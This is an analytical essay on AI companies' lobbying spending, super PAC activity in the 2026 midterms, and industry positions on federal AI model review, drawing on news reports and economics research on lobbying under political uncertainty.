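On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress its legislative framework for AI. Joel Richard, a lobbyist whose clients include Apple, told Bloomberg Government that the framework lacked the details needed to write a law (*Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists*, 2026). Lobbyists had focused on the White House for more than a year, but within days they were planning to spend more time with legislators, according to Bloomberg Government's *K Street Shifts AI Lobbying to Where the Power Is Going—Congress* (2026). Six weeks later the reports of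 an executive order made the White House the main target again.

A company that had moved all its lobbying to Congress in March would have been badly placed in May. It was safer to move only part of it, which is easier for a company that can afford two teams.

Trump's order of December 2025 told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws by 11 March, but the department missed the deadline, and agencies missed two others due the same day (Axios). Until the list appeared, companies could not tell which state laws the federal government would challenge, so they had reason to lobby both the legislatures that wrote the laws and the federal officials who might challenge them.

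State lobbying began to grow before this. Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big for New York Influence in AI Regulation War* (2025) reports that several large technology companies had increased their spending on AI policy in New York since 2023, and that Anthropic first registered to lobby there in July 2025. New York legislators were considering their own AI safeguards at the time, which could explain the increase even without uncertainty about federal review.

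### What companies disclosed

Lobbyists in Washington received almost $130 million for work on AI in 2025, a record, according to Bloomberg Government. The fourth quarter accounted for $37.2 million of this, up 38 per cent from a year earlier. The administration opposed nearly all federal checks on models that year, so proposals for pre-release review can't explain the record. Companies also lobbied on chip exports, copyright, children's safety online and state laws.

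The table shows four developers' total spending on federal lobbying, in millions of dollars. The figures come from quarterly reports, including Axios (2025), *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (Axios, 2025) and *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (Axios, 2026).

| Quarter | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March 2025 | 0.36 | 0.56 | – | 8.0 |
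| April to June 2025 | 0.91 | 0.62 | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| July to September 2025 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| October to December 2025 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 3.4 | 6.5 |
| January to March 2026 | 1.56 | 1.02 | 2.9 | 7.1 |
| April to June 2026 | 1.97 | 1.20 | 3.57 | 5.99 |

Anthropic's largest increase in lobbying spending in dollars, from $840,000 to $1.56 million, came in the first quarter of 2026, before the company announced Mythos and before officials began to discuss review in public. Its filing for that quarter covered military procurement, supply chain risk and acceptable-use policy, the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon. Its spending rose another 26 per cent in the next quarter, when Commerce imposed the export controls. OpenAI's rose by almost 18 per cent and Meta's fell, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026).

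The upheaval of May and June may therefore have added to spending that was already growing for other reasons. The filings list the subjects a company lobbied on but not how much it spent on each, so they can't show how much was spent on model review. Anthropic's second-quarter filing covered export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards, but also health care and funding for an Energy Department programme.

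*Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying from July to September. *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, by the government watchdog POGO, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 23 per cent more than in the previous quarter and 61 per cent more than a year earlier.

That total implies that the three companies spent about $6.1 million in the second quarter, but the amounts reported for each at the time add up to $4.4 million. POGO may have added fees that outside lobbying firms report separately. Its growth rates are probably more reliable than its total.

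### Money in the midterm elections

A company that can't predict what officials will do next year can also try to influence who holds office. In the United States, it can do this through a super PAC, a political committee that may spend unlimited sums as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, according to a tracker run by the writer Molly White and cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

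The two dominant networks each had one arm for Republicans and another for Democrats, so donors did not have to guess which party would write the rules.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light regulation and one national rulebook that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
| Donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz ($25 million each); Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife, Anna | Dario Amodei ($1 million), among others; Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit |
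| Largest contest | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | About $15 million for Bores |

Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not be spent on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026). The gift could still cover non-election costs, leaving more of the other donors' money for elections.

Bores had co-written New York's RAISE Act, a state law on AI safety, and was running in the June Democratic primary for a House seat. Sledge's analysis of election records puts the networks' combined spending on him at $21.3 million, or 42 per cent of their spending on primaries. That total is slightly lower than Stan's figures imply. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future defeated its target without getting an opponent of regulation in his place.

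The networks were more cautious after that. Only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Observers told Sledge that this reflected public hostility to AI and data centres. The networks may also have favoured candidates in safe seats because those candidates will almost certainly be in Congress when it votes on AI.

The most money spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million from committees linked to Leading the Future, which supported Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, who lost. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts", but Bores, the candidate it had spent the most to support, had also lost. Most Republicans backed by either side in the closest races lost. Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

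Donors gave far more than the super PACs spent on congressional seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers and leading individuals to super PACs and to groups that don't disclose their donors. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left at the end of the campaign. Super PACs on both sides also spent on state elections, according to Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026). Issue One reported that Meta pledged "tens of millions of dollars" in 2025 to its own super PACs, including one called Meta California.

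The Leading the Future network began in August 2025, when federal officials had no plans to review models and the industry was mainly worried about state laws. Confusion over the rules in 2026 gave donors another reason to care who sat in Congress.

### Whether the industry changed its mind

The Next Web's headline about the interviews claimed that Silicon Valley had supported Trump to end AI regulation and was now "begging for rules". This treats the industry as a single donor with a single opinion. Politico did not name the executives it interviewed, so nobody can check whether any of them had donated to bring about deregulation.

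The best-known donors did not publicly change sides. Andreessen and Horowitz funded a network that was still campaigning for light regulation in November. Sacks, the administration's leading opponent of regulation until March, objected in May even to a voluntary scheme.

Anthropic had asked for rules all along. It opposed a federal bar on state AI laws, while OpenAI and Google supported the bar, according to the Washington Examiner. Amodei called for compulsory testing two days before the export controls, so the company's bad experience with them can't have prompted his call.

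OpenAI changed its position more than once. It supported licensing in 2023, later supported a bar on state laws, and indicated in May 2026 that it favoured the voluntary order. But it could want a federal process that is both written and light. Leading the Future, which OpenAI's president helps to fund, also wants a national rulebook.

Microsoft also complained about a lack of clarity. In July its president, Brad Smith, described Washington's policy as "regulation without transparent or complete rules", in the words of a Fortune headline. Lekas asked for a formal process but, in the published accounts, did not say how demanding it should be.

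Some companies that had expected no federal review found that they disliked review under unwritten rules more than review under written ones. That is a real change, but it falls short of support for strict regulation. It is also consistent with their position in May, when their lobbyists told officials they could accept government testing if it was voluntary and CAISI ran it.

### Who gains from lobbying under uncertainty

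Research on other industries supports the idea that political uncertainty leads companies to lobby. In *Firm-Level Political Risk* (2019), Tarek Hassan, Stephan Hollander, Laurence van Lent and Ahmed Tahoun used quarterly earnings calls with investors to measure the political risk facing thousands of American listed companies. Their program calculated how much of each call concerned political risk by finding political phrases close to words such as "risk" and "uncertainty".

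Companies whose calls contained more of this talk invested less and hired fewer people, but lobbied more and gave more to politicians. The pattern remained after the economists accounted for whether the political news was good or bad, which suggests that companies respond to uncertainty itself and not only to the prospect of stricter rules. But this is a correlation, and a bill in Congress could both cause managers to talk about risk and give them something specific to lobby against.

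A second study, *The Dynamics of Firm Lobbying* (2014) by William Kerr, William Lincoln and Prachi Mishra, helps explain which companies benefit. Only about a tenth of the listed companies in the sample lobbied at all, and most of those were large. A company that lobbied one year had a 92 per cent chance of doing so the next. The economists concluded that the cost of starting, such as hiring staff and learning how Washington works, keeps many companies out.

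They tested this with a change in immigration law. The annual limit on H-1B visas, which let companies hire skilled foreign workers, fell from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004. Many companies that needed these workers had never lobbied, and few of them started after the cut. Most of the new lobbying on immigration came from companies that were already lobbying on other issues.

If AI follows the same pattern, a sudden change in policy will mainly increase lobbying by companies that already lobby in Washington. Anthropic is a partial exception, since it had no federal lobbyists until March 2024 and two years later was spending more on lobbying than Nvidia. Few start-ups could raise the money to do that. Neither study shows that lobbying got companies the rules they wanted.

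### Firms and groups with less access

Small AI firms do not all want the same rules. Vered Horesh of Bria AI went to Washington to argue for regulation, and told Bloomberg Government in March that developers who "cut corners on IP and safety" could move faster than those who did not. A firm like Bria gains little when officials negotiate privately with its largest competitors, even if the result is the kind of rule it wants. The smaller and open-source developers who spoke to Fortune (2026) worried instead that a safety framework would entrench closed models, but neither they nor Bria had seen a text they could comment on.

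Civil society groups had to work from leaks, which quickly went out of date. When Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote to Trump in May about the reported review plan, the White House was already moving away from requiring approval. The companies received details of the order on 19 May. Groups without that access turned to open letters and records requests, which produced nothing in time for the August framework.

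Much of the money on both sides of the argument over AI regulation came from AI developers and their investors, so groups with no commercial interest in AI had far less to spend. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the non-profit Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability", but he overlooked Public First, which outspent its rival in the Bores race.

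Officials also lose out, because they have to rely for technical advice on the few companies that build frontier models, and each of those companies has a product to protect. Amazon, which warned about Fable 5, was both an investor in Anthropic and a seller of its models. The published evidence that other models could do the same things came from Anthropic. CAISI could have given officials an independent view, but its assessment was not public and other companies could not challenge it.

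The fear Politico described makes this dependence worse. A developer that fears export controls may keep quiet about a badly designed test or a deadline it can't meet. Officials who hear no objection may assume the scheme is working, and smaller firms that could have pointed out the problem were not at the meeting.
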